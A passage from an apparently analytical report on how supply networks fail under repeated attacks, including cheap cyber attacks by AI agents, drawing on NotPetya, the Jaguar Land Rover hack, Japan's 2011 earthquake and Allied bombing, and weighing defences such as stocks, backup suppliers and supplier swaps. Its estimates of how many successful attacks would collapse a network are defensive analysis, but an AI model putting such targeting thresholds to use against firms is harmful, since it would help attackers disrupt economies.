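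Repairs have not kept up since then. Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону* reports a deputy energy minister's plan to restore 6.2 GW before the winter of 2026/27. Attacks had damaged 9 GW since the start of the previous heating season, so the plan would restore only about two thirds of the damaged capacity even if it fully succeeded. Other preparations were also late. Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*, reported in September that the country's winter resilience plans were 47 percent complete. The strikes also continued. In October, Zelensky counted 76 attacks on electricity, oil and gas facilities in about a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*.

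Repair times vary widely within this campaign. Green Deal Ukraina, an energy policy project, cites reports that attacks in October 2025 affected 60 percent of Ukraine's gas production capacity, and unconfirmed information that 95 percent was working again by mid-November. Large power plants take much longer to repair. *Ukraine Needs At Least One Year to Repair High-Capacity Power Plants* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a US inspector general's document in which US military intelligence estimates that repairs will take at least a year. By the loss-repair formula, a facility that attackers hit after every year of operation is out of action 9 percent of the time if repairs take five weeks, and half the time if they take a year.

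Repaired plants are also easy to find again. *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (Бондаренко, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the national grid company, criticised the endless repair of 10 to 15 outdated plants. He wanted a balanced network of smaller facilities, which would be far harder to locate and destroy.

Ukraine's experience supports the second premise for physical attacks, since outages overlapped long enough to leave the whole country short of power. It does not support the idea of a sudden collapse. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the energy system remained highly vulnerable but avoided collapse in the winter of 2025/26. Operators could ration the remaining electricity through scheduled blackouts, and Ukraine imported more from its neighbours. A valve maker can't ration springs that way if each valve needs one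 and no other firm makes them.

Cyber attacks differ from missile strikes in both repair time and the rate of loss. A missile can destroy a turbine or a transformer, and someone has to build a new one. An attack that locks a coating shop's computers usually leaves its ovens intact, so repairs should be much faster. But AI agents can make a break-in far cheaper than a missile strike. Because the share of firms down depends on the product LT, an attacker whose victims recover in five weeks instead of a year has to succeed about ten times as often to keep the same share down.

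## What recorded disruptions show

Records of real disruptions show how far stoppages spread among firms and how quickly those firms worked around them, whereas in a model the spread depends on the modeller's assumptions. The records therefore test two premises of the threat argument: that supplier networks turn outages into much larger losses, and that defenders can't adapt in time. It is hard to estimate what a firm would have sold if its supplier had kept delivering, so the most useful studies compare the customers of a disrupted supplier with similar firms whose suppliers were unaffected.

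### Disasters at American suppliers

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examines 41 major US disasters between 1978 and 2013, mostly hurricanes, floods and blizzards. Each lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion of damage. The researchers could see who supplied whom because US rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. They followed 2,051 customer firms and compared those that had a supplier in a disaster area to those that did not. They left out suppliers within 300 miles of the customer, because one storm could have struck both.

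The suppliers' sales growth fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points for three quarters. Their customers' growth, which averaged about 10 percent, fell by 2 to 3 points. The customers' drop was largest three to five quarters after the disaster and then faded, but the customers did not make up the lost sales later. This drop is large given that the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the customers' production costs.

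The spread of the damage depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this difficulty in three ways, and on each measure only the hard-to-replace suppliers had a statistically significant effect.

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customers' growth if the supplier has it | Fall if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its industry makes differentiated products | 4.3 points | 0.2 points |
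| It spends heavily on research | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| It holds many recent patents | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |

The damage also reached the customers' other suppliers, whose growth fell by 3.8 percentage points. The moulding firm in the fire-engine chain loses sales in the same way when the valve maker has no springs. Each dollar of sales lost at the disrupted suppliers led to a total of $2.40 in lost sales at their customers.

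Each customer lost a smaller share of its sales than its supplier did. The total loss grew because the customers were much larger companies, so that ratio does not by itself show a growing cascade. A second dataset showed no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

Barrot and Sauvagnat also tested whether customers suffer more when a disaster strikes a large part of the supplier's industry, as would be expected if rivals can't replace one another when many stop at once. They found no such increase, even when more than half of the industry was in the disaster area. This is evidence against strong amplification, but it is not decisive, because most of the disasters slowed suppliers down without closing them for long, and the remaining firms may have had enough spare capacity.

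### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged many more suppliers at once. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced its effects using a credit agency's records of 750,237 Japanese firms, 20,861 of them in the disaster area. They compared firms close to the disaster area in the supplier network with firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away. They excluded every firm in the four worst-affected prefectures to avoid counting damage to roads or buildings as supply problems.

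| Links from a firm in the disaster area | Fall in growth, downstream | Fall in growth, upstream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

These figures cover the year after the earthquake. The groups had not differed significantly the year before. Power shortages do not explain the pattern, because it also appeared in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency and kept its supply. When the researchers replaced the real links with random ones, the effect almost vanished. But among firms with only one plant, the fall at the first link was 2.3 points in both directions. Part of the larger figures may therefore come from companies with their own plants in the disaster area.

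The damage travelled at least four links, much further than in the American data, but weakened on the way. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that the cut would have been 0.21 points without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, so these links roughly doubled the loss. Industrial output was down 13.4 percent in April 2011, but its growth returned to the earlier rate within a year.

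A simulation of the same earthquake gives a far higher ratio. In *Propagation of economic shocks through supply chains*, Inoue and Todo put the loss from damaged production facilities at 0.02 percent of GDP and the loss from disrupted supply at 2.3 percent, over 100 times as much. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the 0.21 points also include damage that spread among firms inside the disaster area. Inoue and Todo also adjusted their model until its simulated production matched Japan's actual production after the earthquake. If the model left out another cause of the fall, such as power shortages, the estimated supply-chain loss would include the effect of that cause too.

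In *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes*, Inoue and Todo (2019) estimate that about 10 percent of firms could each cause damage of more than 10 percent across the supply chains if they failed alone. Firms regularly go bankrupt without causing damage on that scale, which is another reason to prefer the lower estimate. However, simulated shocks spread substantially further when Inoue and Todo (2024) sorted inputs by product instead of by industry.

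The simulation is more useful for showing how a cascade might unfold over time. After 20 days, output had fallen substantially around Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka. After 40 days the damage had spread to wider regions, and after 60 days many firms across the country were still short of supplies. In many runs, production began to recover after about two months and then fell again, probably because shortages were circulating among firms that indirectly supply one another. Officials who saw the first recovery could easily end emergency measures too early.

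Inoue and Todo also simulated a larger earthquake that Japan expects in its industrial heartland. The direct loss was 0.47 percent of GDP and the indirect loss was 10.6 percent. The direct loss was more than 20 times that of 2011, but the indirect loss was less than five times as large. In the reference network, however, each additional group of stopped firms does more damage than the one before until the network collapses. The simulated economy may behave differently because even the smaller 2011 shock reached much of it.

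### NotPetya and the customers of eight firms

The best measurement of how a cyber attack spreads between firms comes from NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian organisations. The initial infections had a shared cause, a tax program widely used in Ukraine, and the software reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

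*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that the NotPetya cyberattack struck directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In many cases, operations stopped for three to four weeks. The paper then compares the profits between 2014 and 2018 of 233 customers of these companies with those of similar-sized firms in the same industry and country.

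After the attack, the customers' yearly profits were lower by 1.3 percent of their assets, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. The eight companies reported losses of $1.8 billion, while their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much. That ratio is rough because the 1.3-point estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points.

However, Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the suppliers of the companies that were hit, or on their customers' customers, so the losses did not cascade as they do when a model network collapses. The direct customers' losses were large in total because each company that was hit had about 29 customers in the sample.

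Alternative suppliers made the biggest difference. Customers with one to four suppliers in the disrupted company's industry lost 2.9 points of profitability, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The firms in the reference network would fall in the first group. But a count of suppliers in a broad industry doesn't show how many of them made the same product, so five can't be assumed to be enough for every part.

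The customers used up cash and drew more on existing bank credit lines, at higher interest rates, which helped them get through without cutting jobs or investment. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same researchers, warns that the outcome could have been much worse if the attack had also struck banks. These customers were listed companies, whereas a coating shop with nine employees may have no credit line.

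Customers also adapted, but slowly relative to the length of the outage. Within six months they had formed 13 to 15 percent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms. In 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. Most of these changes probably came too late to replace deliveries missed in July 2017, but they would have reduced the damage from a second attack on the same companies a year later.

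Maersk adapted much faster, by working without its computers. Its volume fell by only 20 percent during the ten days it took to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, because staff handled the rest manually. Even a company that has lost nearly all its computers may therefore keep delivering.

### Five weeks without cars

The disruption from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) spread mainly in the opposite direction, from a large buyer to its suppliers. On 2 September, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had shut down its systems to limit the damage and that production and sales were severely disrupted. On 23 September, it extended the production pause to 1 October. Two days later, it reported that some of its computer systems were running again, that it was working through a backlog of supplier payments and that its main parts warehouse was returning to full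 operation.

Jaguar Land Rover's production stopped for five weeks from 1 September, as long as the average outage in the reference network, and then resumed in stages. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Counting only the weeks when a firm delivers nothing can therefore leave out months of reduced output.

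In a statement quoted by the security news site teiss, the Centre estimates that the event cost Britain £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected over 5,000 UK organisations. These figures come from a model rather than from the organisations' accounts. The cost could be higher if the attack significantly damaged the systems that control machinery, or if production takes longer than expected to recover. According to the Centre's report, quoted by Pearson for Reuters, the vast majority of the cost was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers.

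JLR itself bore more than half of the cost, according to National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. For every pound JLR lost, others therefore lost less than a pound, a much lower ratio than after NotPetya. The comparison is loose because the two studies count losses differently, but the British losses were clearly large because one company was so important. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) notes that only JLR was attacked.

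Attacks on two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and Co-op, cost between £270 million and £440 million combined, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience*. One likely reason this cost differed from that of the attack on the carmaker JLR is that shoppers can go to another store and food producers can sell to another chain, but a firm that makes door panels for one car model has nobody else to sell them to. According to DW, JLR estimated that its production supported about 104,000 supply-chain jobs, and the government's loan guarantee was mainly for the suppliers' benefit.

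Evidence from other events is mixed on whether harm travels upstream. The Japanese study found a clear effect on suppliers, while the NotPetya study and the American disaster study found none. An outage probably does most harm upstream when suppliers depend heavily on one customer and have little cash. If those suppliers go bankrupt, the harm can spread back downstream to their other customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat quote Ford's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2008 that the collapse of a domestic competitor would threaten Ford because 80 percent of their supplier networks overlapped.

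The JLR case supports the idea that one compromise can hurt thousands of small firms. It offers little evidence that compromising small firms can stop a large one, since the attackers attacked JLR directly. The disruption cost less than 0.1% of Britain's annual GDP, and people could still buy cars from other makers.

### Ball bearings, oil and railways

The Allied air war against Germany is a closer precedent for deliberate industrial attrition than earthquakes or NotPetya, because the bombers repeatedly returned to the same firms. American planners targeted ball bearings, as a network analyst might today, because weapons and machines of all kinds need them and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt.

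The first large raid, on 17 August 1943, cut September output at the town's plants to 35 percent of its previous level. Bombers severely damaged the plants again on 14 October. Yet the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry, concluded in 1945 that the attacks on bearings had no measurable effect on essential war production.

Germany had substantial stocks to draw on while it adapted. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and the government moved production to scattered sites. Much of the equipment could be reused because machine tools had survived better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output was back to its level before the raids. Germany also had time to recover because the attackers, after losing about 60 bombers on the October raid, did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

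Attacks on oil had a very different result. Germany's synthetic fuel plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the main attacks began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Weekly freight car loadings also fell, from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and the Survey regarded the attack on transport as the decisive blow to the German economy. Miners could still dig coal, but power stations and factories ran short because the coal could not reach them.

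Historians and economists have argued over whether bearings were the wrong target or the right one attacked too seldom. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that continued raids of the same intensity would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive* (1962), stressed how readily an economy finds substitutes for a product that planners consider indispensable.

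Substitution is easiest when the industry is small. A few bombs can wreck such an industry, but a government needs only a small share of the nation's workers and machines to rebuild it. Not every bearing has an essential use, so a country can also divert bearings from the least important uses first. Replacing a railway system or most of the fuel supply would take far more resources, and hardly any other industry could spare them, because nearly every industry needs fuel and transport too.

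Comparing the targets can't settle the dispute, because the attacks also differed in persistence. By 1944, long-range fighters could protect the bombers, which let them return whenever workers had repaired a plant. They attacked the large synthetic fuel plant at Leuna 22 times, and its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The bearing industry never faced such a persistent campaign, so nobody knows how it would have coped. Speer's estimate was a guess, although he knew the industry well.

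Speer's scenario is more relevant to AI agents because they can repeat an attack with very little effort if the repaired firm has not fixed the weakness they used.

### Why some shocks spread and others faded

The records suggest that a shock spreads when customers can't find a replacement before their stocks run out. The need for a product does not by itself explain the spread, since ball bearings and oil were both essential. The American disasters and NotPetya show how much replacements matter, and Schweinfurt shows how much stocks can help while engineers look for an alternative.

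Adapting to these disruptions took anywhere from days to about a year. Maersk switched to manual work within days. NotPetya's other victims and their customers needed up to six months to build new supplier relationships, and Germany took about a year to restore its output of bearings. Carvalho and colleagues found, in an early version of their earthquake study, that firms tended to form new trading links if they had partners in the disaster area.

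The premise that defenders can't adapt in time is therefore too strong for a long campaign. It is more plausible for the first few months, after stocks have run out and before new suppliers are ready. An attacker would have to cause a collapse in that period or keep disabling the replacements.

### What the record can't show

None of the cyber attacks described here clearly removed a national capability. NotPetya left Merck unable to fill some vaccine orders, including some from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That would count as a lost capability if people had missed doses they needed at a stated time, but profit figures can't show whether they did. The Change Healthcare attack came closer, because the United States would probably have failed to meet a requirement for prompt medical payments if it had set one, although it could still treat patients.

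The NotPetya study also can't show what happened in Ukraine, the country under attack, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded firms there and in Russia. They left out hospitals, government agencies and private companies as well. Their results describe the accidental damage to large firms elsewhere, most of which could still rely on working banks and undamaged competitors.

A larger problem is that nobody has observed a modern supplier network after an attack as large as those in the models. In the earthquake study, about 2.8 percent of firms were in the disaster area. If the same share of the reference network stopped at random, about 17 of its other 9,720 firms would stop too. But the network collapses when 15.6 percent of its firms are down. We would therefore expect small shocks to have mild effects whether or not a network has a threshold.

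The German economy collapsed in 1945, but Allied armies were occupying the country at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse bombing caused. Even the data on smaller disruptions omit some of the worst outcomes. Carvalho and colleagues could include only firms that reported sales in all three years of their sample, so their estimates leave out any supplier that the earthquake put out of business immediately.

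## Changing the network to prevent cascades

In the recorded disruptions, shocks spread when customers ran out of stock before they found another supplier. The most direct remedies are therefore to have more suppliers and hold larger stocks. Firms can also depend on fewer inputs, and governments can encourage changes in who supplies whom. All of these measures cost money in normal times, and most can become less effective when an attack hits many firms at once.

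### A third supplier

In the reference network, a collapse takes about 1.9 successful attacks a year on each working firm. If every firm had three suppliers for each input instead of two, it would take about 5.7, because the network could lose 35.3 percent of its firms before collapsing instead of 15.6 percent. The total number of successful attacks needed per week would rise less, from 313 to 705, because fewer working firms would be left to attack.

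These figures assume that any one supplier can fill a customer's whole order. If each of the three could fill only half of it, and a firm stopped unless it got its full supply, the firm would need two working suppliers for each input. The network would then collapse with only 4.7 percent of its firms down, which would take about 0.5 successful attacks per working firm per year. Having two suppliers that can each fill the whole order is therefore much safer than having three that can each fill only half. Many real firms can run at a reduced rate when supplies are short, which would weaken this effect.

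A third supplier for every input would add 20,000 links to the reference network. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) models such a backup as an idle link that costs the buyer a fixed amount each period. The buyer also has to find a second supplier with a compatible product, and some buyers can't find one for every input. If a firm had an 80 percent chance of finding a backup for each of five inputs, it would have backups for all five only about a third of the time.

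A firm's extra suppliers can also make its customers' extra suppliers less useful. Suppose a spring maker can buy coated wire from two shops. Each shop buys powder from a different maker, and each powder maker is down 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Buying from one shop leaves the spring maker without wire 10 percent of the time, and adding the second cuts this to 1 percent. If both shops buy from both powder makers, powder shortages stop each shop only 1 percent of the time, but they always stop both at once. The second shop no longer protects the spring maker from these shortages, so the spring maker may drop it, and an attack on the remaining shop would then stop the spring maker too.

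*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) derives this effect in a general model and concludes that firms diversify too little when they don't know who supplies their suppliers. In the resulting networks, disruption downstream can jump when failures among the firms at the start of the chain become slightly more correlated. A planner could in principle design a network that avoids the problem, or arrange for downstream firms to compensate upstream ones for choosing different sources.

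### Five weeks of stock

If customers in the reference network hold five weeks' supply of each input, a collapse takes about 7.7 successful attacks per working firm per year. The calculation assumes that stocks are full at the start of each outage and that outage lengths are exponentially distributed, so an outage that has lasted a month is no more likely to end tomorrow than one that began today. Outages average five weeks, so 37 percent of them outlast the stock, and those continue for another five weeks on average. A stopped supplier therefore affects its customers for only 37 percent of the time it is down. Attackers have to keep 42.5 percent of firms down to make 15.6 percent unavailable to their customers.

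The benefit depends heavily on the pattern of outages, even when the average length stays at about five weeks.

| Pattern of outages | Downtime that five weeks' stock does not cover | Successful attacks per working firm per year at collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All last exactly five weeks | None | No cascade |
| Exponential distribution | 37% | 7.7 |
| Nine in ten last three days, the tenth 46 weeks | 82% | 2.4 |

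The assumption of full stocks is the weakest part of the calculation. At 7.7 attacks a year, a firm works for less than seven weeks between outages. If it can make 10 percent more than its customers use, it can rebuild only about five days' stock in that time. If each outage empties the stock and customers can rebuild it only at this rate, the figure falls from 7.7 to roughly 3 attacks a year. The calculation also leaves out the stocks that customers could use when a supplier stops for lack of parts rather than because of an attack, which is an error in the other direction.

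Five weeks' stock is about a tenth of a year's purchases. If storage and finance cost 20 percent of the stock's value per year, holding it adds about 2 percent to the cost of the input. A valve maker that uses 1,000 springs a week at £2 each would need to hold £10,000 worth of springs, which is very little compared with five weeks of lost work at the pump builder and the assembler. Stocks are less practical for perishable goods and for parts whose design changes often.

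### How much delay a network can absorb

A stock is one kind of time buffer, meaning the delay that a firm can absorb before it has to pass any on. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2024), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, model how delays spread when each step in a schedule has to wait for several earlier ones. For a supplier network, the rule works as follows:

1. A firm waits for the latest of its K deliveries.
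2. Its buffer absorbs up to B days of that delay.
3. The firm adds a random delay of its own and passes the total on to its customers.

If firms' own delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of one day, the critical buffer is the larger solution of

B × exp(1 − B) = 1/K.

A firm that waits for two deliveries needs a buffer of 2.7 days, one that waits for five needs 4.0 days, and one that waits for ten needs 4.9 days. Delays eventually die out if the buffer is above this critical size, but otherwise the average delay grows at every step by the shortfall. With five deliveries and a buffer of three days, the shortfall is one day, so the average delay after 20 steps is about 20 days.

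Buffers only slightly above the critical size still allow occasional very large waves of delay, so a safe network needs a margin above that size. Cost-cutting tends to reduce this margin, as it does inventory in general. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) compares such buffers to the capital that regulators require banks to hold.

A government can't yet use the model to decide how much stock to require. Data on firms seldom include stocks, so when Moran and colleagues ran the model on real data, they used records of contacts among pupils at a high school and employees at a workplace. Both groups had a critical buffer, although the change around it was smoother than in the basic model. The model assumes that every firm has a full buffer at each step, whereas real stocks run down after repeated delays. It also assumes that very long delays are rare, which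 may not be true of cyber attacks that stop firms for weeks.

### Needing less from others

A firm can also protect itself by redesigning its product to need fewer essential inputs, as German engineers did when ball bearings ran short. In the reference network, if half of all firms needed only one essential input, attackers would have to keep 24 percent of firms down to cause a collapse, or stop each working firm about 3.3 times a year. Redesign takes time and may make products worse, so it suits parts whose makers are hard to replace. *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* (2023) reports that having many raw materials can itself make a network fragile.

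Some firms could become self-sufficient, for example by making essential parts themselves. If a randomly chosen 10 percent of firms in the reference network could work without any supplier, the collapse threshold would rise only from 15.6 to 18.4 percent. Once about 17 percent of firms were self-sufficient, the network would decline gradually instead of collapsing abruptly. Attackers could still stop the self-sufficient firms directly.

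Choosing the firms well could reduce the number required. In *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011) studied pairs of networks like the power stations and control computers described earlier. With an average of four links per node, about 40 percent of nodes had to be independent of the other network for the decline to be gradual when those nodes were chosen at random, but about 10 percent was enough when the nodes with the most links were chosen. Choosing the most-linked nodes also kept the pair together until one network had lost about 65 percent of its nodes, compared with 45 percent when the same number were chosen at random.

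In networks made of several clusters, choosing nodes with high betweenness worked better than choosing those with the most links. A node has high betweenness when many of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through it. Such a node may have few links but still join two clusters.

The choice of which nodes to make independent also depends on which network they belong to. When failures began among the power stations, making the best-connected power stations and their partner computers independent of each other helped little. Choosing the pairs with the best-connected computers worked much better. Random failures hit a protected power station as often as any other, but a well-connected computer that no longer needs its power station keeps working and holds its own network together. If the same is true of suppliers, a campaign against small firms would be a reason to help their best-connected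 customers work without them for a while.

Schneider and colleagues applied the method to a map of Italy's power grid (310 nodes) and its communication network (39 servers). They paired each server with the nearest power station and simulated the random failure of 14 servers. Making four servers independent left much more of the system working.

An independent server needs its own power supply, and an independent power station needs another way to communicate. These are ordinary purchases, but a valve maker that wanted to make its own springs would need new machines and skilled workers. The researchers also warn that too much separation between the networks can stop the system from doing its job.

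### Swapping suppliers

Two firms can sometimes make a network safer by exchanging suppliers, without anyone adding capacity. Suppose two pump builders each have two valve makers, either of which could fill the builder's whole order. The first builder's valve makers both buy springs from one spring maker, and the second builder's both buy from another. If either spring maker stops, one pump builder loses both its valve suppliers. Now suppose one valve maker from each pair swaps spring makers with the other. If a spring maker then stops, each pump builder loses only one valve supplier, and both keep working.

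The two valve makers have no reason to arrange this swap. Each would still buy the same number of springs from one equally reliable firm, so its own risk wouldn't change, and it would have to test new springs and negotiate a new contract. The pump builders would gain, but they may not know who makes the springs.

*Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* tests how much such swaps could achieve. Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner took two groups of connected firms from Ecuador's tax records and two from Hungary's, each with about 1,000 firms. Their program repeats four steps:

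1. Pick two supply links at random that join the same pair of industries, such as two links from spring makers to valve makers.
2. Exchange the suppliers. If one delivery is larger than the other, split it and exchange only the matching part.
3. Recalculate the Economic Systemic Risk Index of every firm and take the average.
4. Keep the swap if the average has fallen. If it has risen, usually undo the swap, but sometimes keep it.

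The program keeps some bad swaps because always choosing the swap that looks best at the time can lead to a dead end. It becomes stricter about which bad swaps it keeps as it proceeds. The amount of each type of input a firm receives stays the same, and no firm's total sales may change by more than 20 percent.

| Group of firms | Change in average index after selected swaps | After random swaps |
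| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecuador, soft drinks | −50% | +9% |
| Ecuador, seafood | −42% | +2% |
| Hungary, car industry | −33% | +7% |
| Hungary, food | −16% | +4% |

Random swaps did not lower the average index in any of these groups, which suggests that firms' actual choices are about as risky for the whole network as random ones, as would be expected if firms ignore systemic risk or can't see it. The gains were smaller where most of the risk came from a handful of firms, probably because few permitted swaps could make those firms less critical.

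Supply links change so often that a government might only have to steer changes that would happen anyway. Zelbi and colleagues cite evidence from Hungary that about 55 percent of supply relationships disappear within a year. The program needed about 10,000 swaps when they ignored delivery sizes and about ten times as many when they included them. They compare the 10,000 swaps to two or three years of normal turnover. They think a small number of swaps probably accounts for most of the improvement, but they have not identified which ones.

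These are the best measured gains for any change to a network's structure, but they come from a simulation and may be hard to obtain in practice. The program treats any two firms with the same industry code as interchangeable and ignores distance and quality. The researchers did not estimate the effect on prices or productivity. The average index measures the damage from one firm failing, so the result does not show that the rewired networks would withstand a thousand failures at once. Some swaps could even make a previously harmless pair of firms dangerous.

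### The right amount of connection

Links between separate networks can help prevent cascades when one network has spare capacity that the other lacks. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht model two power grids in which each node can hold a limited load. When a node exceeds its limit, it passes one unit of load to each neighbour, and the neighbours may then exceed theirs.

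In the paper's main simulation, each node had three links within its own grid. As the share of nodes with a link to the other grid rose from 0.1 to 7.5 percent, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of one grid fell by about 70 percent, because the second grid absorbed excess load. Beyond that point, large cascades became more common again, because load returned from the other grid and the extra links let the system carry more load in total.

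The number of links that was best for one grid was not best for both together. Adding links made the largest cascades across the whole system larger and small cascades more frequent. If one grid had more capacity than the other, the best number of links also differed between them.

Like this load, orders that move from a stopped spring maker to its rivals use up spare capacity. But a spring maker with too many orders can turn some away and keep working, so supplier networks probably suffer less from this type of overload than power grids do.

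Banks face a similar trade-off. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that widely shared debts make a banking system safer against small losses but more vulnerable to large ones. As a simplified example, suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of £10 million, and one of them fails.

| Loss to the other banks | All ten banks are linked | Two separate groups of five |
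| --- | --- | --- |
| £60m | Each loses £6.7m and none fails | Four lose £15m each and fail |
| £180m | Nine lose £20m each and fail | Four lose £45m each and fail |

Separate groups withstand the large loss better because it can't reach the other five banks. Depositors and other outside creditors bear part of it instead. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that banks don't choose the safest arrangement on their own, because they consider how their decisions affect their direct creditors but not the rest of the network.

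Splitting the reference network into ten separate groups of 1,000 firms would have a similar effect. Attackers would still need to keep about 1,563 firms down to collapse all ten groups, but about 156 would be enough to collapse one if they knew which firms belonged to it. The split is worthwhile if each group can build fire engines on its own, because the other nine would keep building them. If the country's only assembler is in one of the groups, the split makes it easier to stop the country from building fire engines at all.

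The banking result does not apply to every supplier network. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast it with economies in which a shortage reduces production roughly in proportion. In those economies, the risk of a large downturn depends on how unequal firms' connections are, not on how many links there are. For goods whose shortages have this proportional effect, a government would gain more from reducing the economy's dependence on a few central firms than from changing the number of links.

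### When everyone protects themselves at once

Stocks and backup suppliers help most if firms arrange them before a crisis. If all valve makers try to raise their stocks of springs from one week's supply to two over a month, their orders rise by a quarter. If attacks have just stopped some of the spring makers, this extra demand makes the shortage worse. Valve makers then see that springs are scarce and order even more.

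*When Protection Hurts* (Wadhwa, 2026) models this behaviour in two parts. For a single firm, a stronger defensive reaction reduces the damage from a disruption, but the cost of the reaction grows with the square of its strength. In one example, a firm that does nothing loses 10 units. The best reaction has a strength of 4.2 and cuts the total loss to 4.6. At a strength of 11, the total loss is 12.5, which is more than the firm would lose by doing nothing.

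In the second part, firms also react to one another. The total reaction depends on how much further reaction each unit causes among the firm's trading partners. If each unit causes 0.8 more, which cause another 0.64, and so on, the total settles at five times the original reaction, but if each unit causes 1.2 more, the total grows without limit. Wadhwa simulated 12 connected firms, one of which suffered a larger shock than the rest. The total reaction levelled off at about 66 units when each unit caused 0.8 more, but when each caused 1.2 more, it reached 326 after ten rounds and 14,591 after thirty.

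Real reactions cannot grow forever, because firms run out of money and storage space. Wadhwa did not estimate the model's numbers from data and tried only one small network, so the model shows how overreaction could spread but not how likely it is. The mechanism is still plausible enough to matter when governments announce an attack, since a warning that springs may run short could prompt hoarding that causes the shortage. England's 2021 limit on restocking blood tubes guarded against such hoarding.

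Wadhwa recommends sharing information and coordinating responses. A buyer who knows that the spring maker will reopen in two weeks has less reason to order two months' supply. Buyers can also avoid the problem by building stocks slowly in quiet times, when producers can meet the extra demand.

### Sharing a supply map safely

Nearly all of these measures work better with a map of who supplies whom. Without one, a pump builder can't know that both of its valve makers depend on the same spring maker, and a government can't know which firms most need stocks. But if the map leaked, it could remove much of the protection that comes from attackers not knowing the network.

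Researchers already take precautions. Zelbi and colleagues worked with tax records that listed firms by industry code, without names, and Brummitt and colleagues removed sensitive details from their power grid data before publishing it. But removing names does not always hide a firm's identity. If a country has only one fire-engine assembler, anyone can identify it from its industry code, and its links then help to identify its suppliers.

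It is safer to answer firms' questions than to give them the map. An agency that holds the records could tell a pump builder that its two valve makers share an important supplier, without naming that supplier. It could also tell a firm privately that many others depend on it. The agency would have to limit each firm to questions about its own suppliers and watch for unusual patterns of questions, so that an attacker couldn't rebuild the map by asking many small ones. The agency would be an attractive target, so it should keep the full map on computers that aren't connected to the internet and give few people access.

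*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* finds that if firms learned more about the network, each would be better off, but the network could become more fragile. A spring maker that learns its two coating shops depend on the same powder makers might drop one shop to save money instead of looking for a shop with a different source. The agency's warning would be more useful if it included the name of an alternative supplier that had agreed to be listed.

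Secrecy also keeps defenders ignorant of their own supply networks. The Pentagon has difficulty identifying suppliers beyond its second tier, but this protects those suppliers only if attackers can't find them by other means. Public contracts, company websites and stolen emails reveal supply links, and AI agents may make this information easier to collect. If a government doesn't map its own network, an attacker could therefore have a better map of it than the government does.

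## Defending and restoring firms under mass attack

A network with more suppliers and larger stocks can survive more outages. Defenders can also reduce outages by stopping more attacks or restoring firms sooner. If there are enough repair teams, the two approaches are equally effective, because the share of firms down depends on the rate of successful attacks multiplied by the average length of an outage.

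Suppose each working firm in the reference network suffers four successful attacks a year and stays down for five weeks each time. About 28 percent of firms would then be down, far more than the network can survive. Halving either the attack rate or the length of each outage would leave 16 percent down, still slightly too many, while halving both would leave 9 percent.

When teams are scarce, shorter repairs also let each team help more firms. The table gives the number of successful attacks per working firm per year at which the network collapses.

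| Time a team spends on each repair | 500 teams | 1,000 teams | Always enough teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 weeks | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
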